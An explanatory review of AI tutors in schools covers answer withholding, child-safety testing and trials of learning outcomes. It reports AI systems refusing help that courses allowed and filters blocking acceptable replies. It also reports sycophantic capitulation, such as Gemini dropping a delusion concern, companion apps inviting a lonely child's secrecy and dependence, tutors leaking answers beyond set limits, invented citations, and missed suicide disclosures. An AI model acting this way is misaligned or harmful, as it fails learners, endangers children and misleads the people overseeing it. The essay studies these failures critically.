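"Safety" is a poor word for this problem, because whether a reply that gives too much help does any harm depends on who reads it and when. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* makes this point about authorization: the same text can break the rules of an exercise and be appropriate in a worked solution that the teacher has released. A reply that encourages self-harm is not appropriate in any setting. A student who sees an answer too early can also recover by doing another problem.

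The broad definition also creates a practical problem. Every model in SafeTutors had a metacognitive harm rate above 60% in single exchanges, and this category includes correcting an answer before the student has tried to check it. A school that read "unsafe" in its usual sense would have to reject them all, and could not tell a tutor that explains too much from one that encourages a lonely pupil to confide in it. Over-helping is better treated as a failure of helpfulness, whereas emotional attachment, which SafeTutors puts in its relationship category, is a safety problem in the usual sense.

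### The case for withholding answers

The argument for withholding answers is that learning a skill takes effort, which a full answer removes, so tutors should make students do the work themselves, at least by default. England's standards for AI products in schools also expect tutors to withhold answers by default.

VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learning to assemble a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to put everything together and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". In a more recent trial in Turkish high schools, practice with an unrestricted chatbot lowered later exam scores, but practice with a version that gave guidance instead of answers did not.

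Research on worked examples complicates the first premise. A worked example is a problem with its full solution, which the student studies before trying a similar problem. According to *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, many studies have found that such examples help, particularly students with little prior knowledge, because studying a solution takes less mental capacity than searching for one. A student who has never seen an equation like 3x + 5 = 20 might put effort into trying one number after another until 5 works, without learning anything about subtracting 5 from both sides.

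Beginners do not automatically benefit. The researchers were surprised that the experiment in that paper did not find that students with more and less prior knowledge gained from different materials. Another solution can waste time for students who already know the method. For this exception, Pavlik and Koedinger's *Generalizing the Assistance Formula* cites a 2001 paper by Kalyuga and others, *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*.

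Worked examples also weaken the second premise, since a full answer removes only some kinds of effort. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) cites research in which students learned from full solutions only if they explained the reason for each step to themselves. A tutor could therefore show how to solve 2x + 7 = 15, ask the student why it subtracted 7 from both sides, and then have the student solve 3x + 5 = 20. It can't count on students to explain the steps unprompted, because many use help to save effort.

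The third premise is the weakest, because a student who does not get the answer may give up instead of doing the work. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) lists frustration and wasted time among the drawbacks of withholding too much help. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, warns that a tutor that refuses too often sends students back to the unrestricted chatbots it was supposed to keep them from using. How much refusal students will tolerate is still unknown, but it probably depends on how soon their homework is due.

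Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. Students flounder with too little help, but with too much they may disengage or fail to form lasting memories. *Assistance dilemma*, a short account from the learning-science research centre LearnLab, argues that to resolve the dilemma, researchers would have to find out how much help works best for a given goal and state of knowledge, rather than pick a side. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model* describes a chemistry study that compared worked examples, a middle level of help and problem solving with no tutor. Its results favoured the middle level.

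An invented case in Chen and colleagues' teaching benchmark shows why test scores aren't enough to decide how much help to give. A tutor takes two learners, Avery and Blair, through the same six-step procedure. Avery fails the two hardest steps, just as the tutor's help drops to almost nothing. Blair succeeds at every step, but the tutor gives heavy direction throughout. A week later, Avery scores 5 out of 6 and Blair scores 3. Although Blair scored lower, Blair has never had the chance to work alone. Chen and colleagues count it as correct to give Avery more targeted help and Blair less help.

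Tutoring benchmarks often don't account for differences in how much help students need. Even a well-chosen worked example for a complete beginner could lose marks under the criteria that *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) draws from several of these benchmarks.

The argument supports giving hints by default, since most students who ask about 3x + 5 = 20 have seen equations before and lose little by getting a hint. But the assistant should offer other help when a student is stuck. A worked example on a different problem often works well, because it shows the method and leaves the original problem for the student to solve.

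### Ways to limit help, and what they cost

**Required first attempts.** The simplest limit is to give no help until the student has submitted something, which also gives the tutor a mistake to respond to. But a student with no idea how to begin is stuck, and one who only wants the answer can type anything. Pisan built a softer version into a tutor for two university data structures courses, where students could get more help by showing some code. At first the software treated messages such as "here is my code, what is wrong?" as questions instead of attempts, so students who had done the work did not get the extra help.

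**Staged hints.** Pisan's tutor has a ladder of eight levels of help. They were designed for programming, but they carry over to the equation.

| Level | Type of help | For 3x + 5 = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encourage | "Good idea to check your answer." |
| 1 | Restate the problem | "You're looking for the number that makes both sides equal." |
| 2 | Point to a concept | "Look at the notes on inverse operations." |
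| 3 | Ask about the next step | "What could you do to remove the 5?" |
| 4 | Describe the approach | "Undo the addition first, then the multiplication." |
| 5 | Work through a different problem | "2x + 7 = 15, so 2x = 8 and x = 4." |
| 6 | Give a solution with gaps | "3x = 20 − __, so x = __ ÷ 3." |
| 7 | Give the full solution | "3x = 15, so x = 5." |

Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest level of help allowed. It uses the student's record, not the message, so students can't raise the limit by pleading. Students with weaker records get a higher limit. Only the instructor can unlock level 7. A filter removes solution code from the reply, and a model judge checks risky drafts.

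Pisan tested the system with about two dozen messages per run from scripted students. In the first run, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit on help under pressure, and the judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests for help. Some of these replies were to capable students, whose good records had given them a limit too low for any useful debugging hint. The judge sent back others because the tutor had invented citations to course material, not because it had helped too much. After several rounds of fixes, every reply stayed within the limit and the judge sent back none of the replies to honest requests. A late problem was that the tutor gave away an answer without writing code, by telling the student exactly which symbol to change.

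Two dozen scripted messages are too few to predict how the tutor would do with a real class. Adak and colleagues point out that keeping to a help limit does not show that the learner benefits.

Hossain and colleagues measured how often AI programming tutors revealed answers when the course allowed only hints. GPT-4o-mini with strict instructions revealed them for 22.7% of such requests, and the researchers' own system, EduGuard, for 9.8%. A system given course material but no rules about help had the highest rate, 31.2%. When a student asked for the full code for a lab, this system returned nearly all of it from the lab instructions. EduGuard's rate rose to 27.0% without the component that chooses between explaining, hinting and refusing.

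Filters also block good replies. EduGuard's claim checker refused or rewrote 5.4% of acceptable replies at its loosest setting and 18.6% at its strictest. In a sample of the system's errors, 15% were refusals to give help that the course allowed.

**Training.** Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many practice conversations and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor on conversations with a simulated student. The score for each conversation was:

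score = share of correct answers by the student afterwards − penalty, if a model judge rejects the tutoring

The judges rejected conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away or was otherwise unhelpful. Raising the penalty made the tutor more restrained, but the student then solved fewer problems.

| Penalty | Conversations in which the tutor revealed the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
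|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 cut revealed solutions by 64 percentage points and lowered success by 5 points. Further restraint reduced success more. Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 Flash revealed the solution in 0.9% of conversations, but the student's success rate rose by only 4.3 points.

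These drops in task completion probably overstate any loss of learning. The simulated student answered the same problem again with the whole conversation in view, so it could copy a solution the tutor had revealed.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, removed that shortcut. After the conversation, their simulated student gets a similar problem with different numbers or a new story, and can see only its own messages from the conversation. They also replaced the adjustable penalty with two strict conditions. A conversation earns credit only if everything the tutor says is correct and the tutor does not give away the solution.

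In this test, the tutor could give fewer solutions without reducing the student's improvement. A small tutor trained with both conditions gave the solution in 31% of conversations, compared with 61% for one trained without them. The simulated student achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with either tutor. Copying no longer brought any benefit, but nothing discouraged the tutor from giving solutions until the researchers added a rule against it.

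However, the test is crude. Two older tutors that gave the solution away in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced about half as much improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from the student's own attempts.

Newer general-purpose models need less correction. Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of the same conversations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%. Instructions also reduce over-help. On a separate set of simulated lessons, Claude Opus 4.8's score for avoiding over-help rose from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1 when the prompt included the scoring criteria.

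After training, the largest of the new tutors asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, as a good teacher might. But as a side effect, it stopped setting independent work altogether. A tutor normally withdraws scaffolding over several problems until the student can manage alone. Macina and colleagues had scored each conversation on a single problem, so training never rewarded the tutor for withdrawing help.

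## Harmful content, emotional dependence and missed distress

A feedback assistant can endanger pupils as well as hinder their learning. It may produce harmful or age-inappropriate content, such as advice on buying drugs or an explicit description of sex for a 12-year-old. It may encourage emotional dependence, in which a pupil relies on the software for comfort or company and turns less to other people. It may also miss distress and fail to direct a pupil who discloses abuse or suicidal thoughts to someone who can help.

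Harmful content, emotional dependence and missed distress need different tests. A reviewer can usually recognize harmful content in a single reply. Dependence grows over weeks, so one reply can only show whether the assistant encourages it. Missed distress is harder to spot, because a reply that overlooks it may still be polite and accurate.

### Why homework tools face these dangers

Pupils can type anything into a homework assistant. They may disclose a personal problem in an essay, or move from a biology question to one about drugs. Many assistants run on general-purpose models. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Gemini K–12, Google's chatbot for schools, is the consumer version of Gemini with features added to comply with school privacy laws. Pupils can use it at any hour, including when no teacher or counsellor is at work.

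Internet Matters, a British online-safety organization, found that children use chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship and advice about their feelings and bodies. Common Sense Media (2025) argues that good homework help can lead teenagers to trust a chatbot too much on mental health. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students*, 60% of US educators said that students confide in AI instead of teachers, counsellors or parents. The survey came from Linewize, a digital-safety company with a commercial interest in the result, and its respondents were school staff, not students.

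### Harmful and age-inappropriate content

In May 2025 Forbes tested AI homework tools, including Knowunity's SchoolGPT. The tools gave dangerous dieting advice and instructions for making illegal drugs, according to summaries of the results in ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025) and Movieguide's *How AI Is Putting Your Kid at Risk Right Now*.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, published its tests of Gemini K–12 in January 2026 and rated the overall risk "High". On accounts marked as under 18, the chatbot sometimes refused sexual questions and sometimes answered them in explicit detail. It also discussed how to get alcohol. Google's settings separate users only into under-18s and adults, so a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old got the same replies, written on average at an 11th-grade reading level.

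Some replies gave a sound warning and then provided the information they had warned about. For instance, Gemini advised against staying up all night and then suggested how to use caffeine to do it. An automatic check that looked only for a warning would pass that reply.

Common Sense Media's assessment gives examples instead of failure rates, so it shows that a school product can fail in these ways but not how often. There is a rough figure for ordinary ChatGPT, which many pupils use for homework. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that it gave harmful advice about half the time when researchers posing as 13-year-olds sent it 20 prepared prompts on each of three topics: self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse.

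Study tools also differ from one another. A student reporter at Radio 1190 asked three of them a few questions about self-harm. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, declined every one, while ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini answered some. This small test is weak evidence, but it suggests that a study tool can be much stricter than its competitors.

### Emotional dependence

The broadest recent comparison is *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety. It covers 11 apps in their default settings. Each app had 104 conversations with a simulated child aged either 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, four for each of 26 risks. A model judge graded all 1,144 conversations, and 47% failed.

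One simulated 10-year-old told Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, that they felt lonely and misunderstood. The reply included "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me." Another app went along with it when a simulated teenager skipped sports practice to keep chatting. Apps built for school did better than companion apps and general assistants. Not flattering the child was the best predictor that an app was safe, which gives schools another reason to test for sycophancy.

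Simulated students may not behave like real ones, and KORA acknowledges that short conversations miss bonds that build up over weeks. The test therefore measures whether an assistant's replies invite dependence, not whether students become dependent.

*A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, 2025) includes the companion app Character.AI among five tools used in education, since pupils can use it to role-play with characters from books or history. The audit found little evidence that this helps them learn.

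Surveys suggest that attachment to AI is fairly common. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a survey of 1,204 American children. Of those who use AI, 20% said they would find it hard to stay away from it, as did 42% of those who use it daily. In the Linewize survey, 45% of school leaders had seen students become emotionally attached to a chatbot or companion. Both surveys cover AI in general, so they don't show how often homework assistants cause this attachment.

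### The dispute over human-like personas

Developers can give an assistant a name, a face and a personality. Bridget Phillipson, England's education secretary, called such software "a machine in human's clothing" and argued in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* that imitating human social cues leads children to trust the software and confide in it to an unhealthy degree. England's product standards, *Generative AI* (2026), accordingly discourage avatars and phrases such as "I think". Common Sense Media credits Gemini K–12, despite its other faults, with consistently telling pupils that it is a computer and refusing romantic role-play.

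The argument for giving an AI tutor a persona is that it encourages pupils to use the tutor, which can't help them otherwise. An evaluation of the maths tutor Goblins credits a teacher-like avatar with attracting pupils. But the features that bring pupils back to the maths may also bring them back for company.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, 27 computer science students each had two text sessions with the same human tutor, presented once as a person and once as an AI. Students rated their connection with the tutor at a median of 19 out of 24 under the human label and 16 under the AI label. The difference was not significant after correction for four comparisons (p = 0.038, against a threshold of 0.0125). Eleven students doubted that an AI could really care about them, and some found its praise artificial. But the human label made others anxious about making mistakes or asking too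 many questions.

Telling students that their tutor is an AI therefore need not make the tutoring less effective, and a student who doubts that the software cares may be less likely to depend on it. However, these students were 18 or 19, each session lasted about half an hour, and the tutor had no avatar. A better test would randomly assign younger pupils to the same tutor with or without an avatar for a term, then compare how much they learned, how often they used it and how much they confided in it.

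Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to allow a friendly tone about the work but prohibit claims of feelings, friendship or secrecy. Those claims add nothing to a lesson, and the Character.AI reply shows how they can appear to a lonely child.

### Missed distress

The best figures on missed distress come from Common Sense Media (2026), which tested Google Search with more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Many pupils use Google Search on school laptops. Schools cannot turn off its AI Overview, which puts a generated answer above the search results, or its AI Mode, which answers in a conversation.

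Google's AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026). One tester asked how to give a parent access to an email account "after im gone" and got help with the account settings. When testers using a child's account disclosed substance abuse, AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral 77% of the time and AI Overview 63%. Some answers recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had been out of service since 2023.

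Google replied that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people use Search. It also said that it could not reproduce many of the responses, that Search displays crisis hotlines when relevant, and that parents can turn Search off. The 29% figure concerns children who have said something about suicide. Google's first objection is fair if someone reads the figure as the failure rate for ordinary searches, but it matters little to these children that most searches are about something else. Distressed children also do not always speak plainly, so handling ambiguous queries is part of the task.

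A response may have occurred even if testers cannot reproduce it. AI Overview and AI Mode gave substantially different answers to more than four in ten history questions when testers repeated them. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) quotes the evaluators as saying that when stakes are this high, "some homogeneity is preferable to variability".

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that ran the test, takes money from companies whose products it evaluates. It says it has full editorial control over its results.

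Gemini K–12 recognized some clear signs of crisis in short chats but often lost track of them in longer ones. In one conversation, it correctly raised a concern about delusions but dropped it when the tester denied having a problem. This is the same sycophancy that makes a tutor abandon a correct truss solution, but the stakes are much higher. Common Sense Media had found in November 2025 that general chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", scattered signs that together indicate a crisis. Meta responded that the tests came before important safety updates (Education Week, 2025).

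More pupils may now encounter these problems. Torney explains in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that in August 2026 Google switched on a Gemini tab in Classroom for many under-18 accounts at schools that had already given pupils access to Gemini. Administrators can't block conversations about mental health without turning off the chatbot.

For Atabey's audit, researchers tested MagicSchool and Grammarly's chat tool between December 2024 and February 2025 and again in August 2025. LSE's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025) reports that MagicSchool could give British children American helpline numbers, and that it engaged with a child seeking help only after several explicit mentions of suicide. Grammarly's chat tool gave British emergency numbers and advised the child to speak to a trusted adult, but Atabey could not establish whether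 Grammarly alerts anyone at the school about such a conversation.

### How filters and alerts work

A filter blocks messages or draft replies that it flags as harmful. The simplest filters search for words on a list. More advanced ones use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, to estimate how likely the text is to concern a topic such as self-harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the text or replaces it with a standard message.

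An alert can use the same estimate, but it sends the message to a person. In an English school, this person is normally the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection.

Both systems can raise a false alarm, for example by treating a pupil's remark that "this essay is killing me" as a disclosure. They can also miss a disclosure, as when a pupil asks about email access "after im gone" and the software treats it as a technical question. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message catches more disclosures but causes more false alarms.

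### One real alert in 112

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is a real disclosure. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages:

- 100 are real disclosures, of which the detector catches 90 and misses 10
- 999,900 are not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them

The safeguarding lead receives 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real and 9,999 are false, so about one alert in 112 is real. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, but software that never sent an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

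The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Real disclosures caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the detector catches only 60% | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |
| Disclosures are ten times as common | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |

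KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* points out that only the AI companies can see how often distress appears in children's chats, so nobody else knows which row is closest to reality. A school should therefore ask a vendor for the number of alerts and confirmed disclosures at comparable schools, as well as the detector's accuracy.

Under the original assumptions, a school of 1,000 pupils who each send 20 messages a week would have about 200 false alarms and two real disclosures in that time. At five minutes per alert, the safeguarding lead would spend nearly 17 hours a week reading alerts, and might well start to skim. The detector would still miss a disclosure about once every five weeks. An alert sent at midnight may not be read until morning, so the reply itself has to direct the pupil to emergency help.

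False alarms also affect pupils' privacy. A pupil who sends 20 messages a week for 40 weeks would trigger about eight false alarms a year, so an adult would eventually read private messages from nearly every pupil. Some might reveal a pupil's sexuality or a family's immigration problem. If the school explains the monitoring, some pupils will stop confiding in the assistant, which may be good if they talk to a counsellor instead but bad if they talk to nobody. If the school conceals it, pupils will probably find out from the first one called in over a private message.

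Detectors that read whole conversations can combine weak signs, so they may miss fewer cases and raise fewer false alarms, but they analyse more of what pupils write. Gemini K–12 keeps transcripts that administrators can search, but staff have little ability to receive alerts about them. Pupils therefore lose some privacy without much assurance that anyone will notice a disclosure.

### When to answer, refuse or refer

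A topic alone rarely determines the right response. These invented messages show how it can change within one subject.

| Situation | Answer | Refuse | Refer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: genocide | "Why did ordinary people take part in the Rwandan genocide?" | "Write a post telling my class that the victims deserved it." | "Boys at school keep telling me my family should have been killed too." |
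| Biology: drugs | "How do opioids slow a person's breathing?" | "How could I make some at home?" | "My friend took something and won't wake up." |
| A pupil who is stuck | "I'm too stupid for this." | Nothing to refuse | "I'm too stupid for this. Everyone would be better off without me." |

**Genocide.** Refusing the first history question would prevent the pupil from studying a standard topic, so a filter that blocks words such as "killed" is unsuitable for a history class. Opinions differ on how much detail to give. Common Sense Media cites Gemini's detailed discussion of Aztec torture methods as a questionable educational use, but a teacher covering the Aztecs might disagree. The right amount also depends on the pupil's age, which the assistant may not know. Telling it would help but would mean sharing more personal data.

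**Drugs.** The assistant should explain how opioids work but refuse to explain how to make them. If a pupil says a friend has taken drugs and is unconscious, it should first tell the pupil to call emergency services. People disagree about cases in between, such as a 16-year-old who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together. Common Sense Media thinks a school assistant should refuse some of the substance-use questions that Gemini answered. Supporters of harm reduction would reply that a pupil who has already decided to take something needs to know the danger. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) records that a California student died of an overdose after getting drug advice from ChatGPT, which is a strong argument against letting a chatbot advise on doses. A short warning not to combine the drugs, with a referral to a nurse or drug service, tells the pupil about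 the danger without explaining how to take them.

Most pupils who write "I'm too stupid for this" are frustrated with the problem. Referring them to a crisis hotline would be inappropriate, and replying "You're brilliant!" would be flattery. The tutor in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* had a better script for students who had struggled, which attributed the trouble to the task by calling it "a particularly tricky one". For the bracket mistake, an assistant could write: "Brackets catch a lot of people out, and your last two lines follow correctly. What does the 2 multiply?"

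It can be hard to tell when the remark means more. If a pupil repeats it for weeks, or adds that everyone would be better off without them, the assistant should direct the pupil to a person and alert the school. After a single remark, a good teacher might ask whether something else is wrong. England's standards ask products to look for "negative emotional cues", as Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, but also to avoid drawing pupils into personal conversations.

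Overton Grange School in London installed a separate chatbot, Quinly, to give distressed pupils calm replies and encourage them to contact services such as Childline, according to Parents News' *First UK school installs AI chatbot to support pupils at risk*. Some pupils may find it easier to tell a machine about their distress before telling a person. Common Sense Media sees no educational reason to send distressed pupils to AI when schools have trained counsellors, but this argument is weaker at night or when a school's counsellor has a long waiting list.

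## Whether students learn more

A school that has dealt with these dangers still has to find out whether students learn more with the assistant than without it. To measure this, researchers have to give every student the same test without the assistant. Marks on work students did with its help aren't enough, because some of that work is the assistant's.

### Scores with help and scores without it

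*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The school had assigned students to classrooms at random, so the researchers could compare whole classes. One group practised mathematics without AI, a second used a plain chatbot called GPT Base, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints that teachers had designed instead of solutions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

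The Machine Herald (2026) reports the results as percentages of the control group's scores. The table shows them as points, based on an assumed control-group average of 40 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 (48% higher) | 33 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 91 (127% higher) | About 40 |

Both chatbots raised practice scores, but GPT Base lowered exam scores. GPT Tutor's guardrails prevented that harm without producing a detectable gain on the exam. Higher homework marks reported by a vendor are comparable to the practice scores, so they don't show that students learned more.

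A plain chatbot does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use any AI tool and which could use none. The students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 SD) on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and they were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

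In Turkey, a student could ask the chatbot to solve the problem they were meant to practice on. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and concepts, and students used AI more often to explain concepts (57%) than to draft text (31%). Students who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains on the test. Those who had AI do the writing produced slightly better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI. However, students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

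Restricting when students can use an AI tutor can even reduce its benefit. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a cash incentive. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

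### The University of Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its own assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the trial and is one of the paper's ten authors, according to the paper and Barshay (2026), *Same researcher, opposite results*. The university had probably hoped for a different result.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a study of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who in each group would add the AI tutor to their course website. Fifteen instructors got it, and the other 15 taught as usual.

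The assistant ran on GPT-4o and retrieved information from course materials that the instructor had selected. Instructors could set it to answer questions directly, which was the default, or to guide students towards an answer. Using it was optional.

| Outcome | Effect in sections of the same course | Effect in all courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD (P < 0.10) |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD | Similar |
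| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD | Similar |
| Pages viewed | −0.37 SD | Similar |

A loss of 0.37 SD moves a median student to about the 36th percentile. The P-value for all courses means that if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in ten. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty, so this evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues think the comparison between sections of the same course is clearer.

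Participation covers discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes. Some of the fall in website activity is harmless, because a student who asks the assistant for a deadline doesn't need to look it up, but skipping a quiz is more serious. Homework scores did not rise either, though practice scores in Turkey did. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

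Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 73.8% of requests, and another 11.3% concerned practice or test preparation. They asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7% of requests, so even an assistant that gave excellent feedback would have had few chances to do so.

### What the losses would mean for each user

In October 2026, education professor Brendan Bartanen published a detailed critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Bartanen points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, and most other courses had almost none.

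These figures make the reported losses hard to believe. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their average loss would be:

loss per user = average loss among everyone with access ÷ share who used it

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would move a median student below the first percentile of the class, and many of these students had used the assistant only once. The same calculation for participation gives an absurd 6 SD (0.90 ÷ 0.15). Even the smaller estimate for all courses implies a loss of 1.9 SD per user. Uptake in the matched courses may have differed from 15%, but at 50% the loss in grades would still be 0.74 SD per user.

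For comparison, 68% of the Middlebury students with access used AI and the average gain was 0.27 SD. This implies a gain of about 0.40 SD per user, which is large but believable.

Bartanen also objects to the word "tutoring". Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, so nearly all students who used it got direct answers. In a passage Bartanen quotes, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings concern the assistant "as configured and introduced in this study" and do not establish the effects of tutoring with more scaffolding.

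### Spillover, chance and imbalance

If the few users can't account for the drop in grades, one possible cause is spillover, an effect on students who never opened the assistant. The newsletter post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) reports the paper's finding that grades fell among these students too. The post suggests that an official assistant made AI seem more acceptable, which may have changed how students worked, for example by leading some to use ChatGPT. Instructors may also have changed their teaching because they expected the assistant to answer questions.

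Spillover is possible, but it would have to be very strong. By the autumn of 2025, students in the comparison courses could also use ChatGPT, and many surely did. An unopened link on a course website would have to change behaviour enough to lower a whole class's grades by more than a third of a standard deviation. Lower grades among non-users are not good evidence of spillover, because they would also occur if the instructors whose courses had the assistant happened to be stricter markers.

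Chance is a bigger concern here than in a trial that assigned 2,379 students individually, because the researchers assigned instructors, which left only 30 independent units. Assuming instructors' average grades typically differ by 0.4 SD, two random groups of 15 would typically differ by about 0.15 SD even without the assistant, and by 0.29 SD or more about one time in twenty. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but it leaves fewer instructors and does not remove differences in how they mark.

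This kind of luck can leave the groups unbalanced despite random assignment. Participation is especially sensitive to it, because an instructor who sets ten online quizzes will record more participation than one who sets two, however hard their students work. Final grades have a similar weakness if they include marks for these activities, since a fall in participation could then lower grades even if students knew just as much.

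Low uptake alone is not quite enough reason to dismiss the findings, although Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably do so. The trial measured the effect of access to the assistant, and access can affect a class in ways other than through use. Still, differences between instructors explain the results more easily than harm from the assistant's replies does. The best check would be to compare each instructor's grades and online activities with those from earlier terms.

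Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Bartanen directly, but they have revised the paper. The October version was titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. An apparently later version, prepared for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, refers to "access" to a tutor in its title and adds the weaker estimate for all courses to its abstract. The October abstract concluded that a tutor "may displace" existing learning activities, while the other concluded that it "may reduce" engagement with them. The main estimates are the same in both versions, so the problem of 2.5 SD per user remains.

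In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) reports that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October. That decision makes sense even if the assistant did no harm, because 85% of students ignored it and nothing suggests the others benefited.

### A trial across 19 universities

A trial published in November 2026 had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) recruited instructors of statistics, data analysis, finance and other applied subjects. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce AI immediately or a term later.

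Instructors designed the AI tools, with technical support from the research team. They built coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, simulations and role-play exercises in which AI played a company's stakeholders. The average class used AI for three teaching purposes.

The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, typically on paper and under supervision, rather than with course grades. They also compared each class with its own results in earlier years. For example, if a class with AI rose from 70 to 74 points while a class without it rose from 72 to 73, the estimated effect would be (74 − 70) − (73 − 72), or 3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any steady gap between a strict instructor's scores and a lenient one's. Such gaps make the Maryland results hard to interpret.

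Scores rose by 0.32 SD with students weighted equally and by 0.26 SD with classes weighted equally. For the first estimate, the data are compatible with effects from 0.06 to 0.59 SD (the 95% confidence interval), so the benefit could be very small or larger than that of most educational programmes. Engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own classes. The trial did not test this explanation, though it may well be right. The comparison classes were still waiting to receive AI, so the result shows that instructor-designed AI was better than no new AI. The researchers would have needed a third group with a centrally designed assistant to show that the instructors' version was better than that.

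Redesigning the course may also have helped, because instructors who work out where students struggle could improve their teaching even if the software were useless. The instructors also probably knew what their exams would cover and could build practice tools to match, which may explain some of the gain. This would be good teaching, but it would make the gain harder to reproduce with an outside product. As planned, the researchers left out classes whose curriculum or assessments changed substantially. This makes comparisons over time fairer, but the result does not cover every class that took part.

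### Trials in Taipei, Harvard and Chile

In 2025, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All students had the same lessons and a chatbot that withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem by estimating the student's skill from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot.

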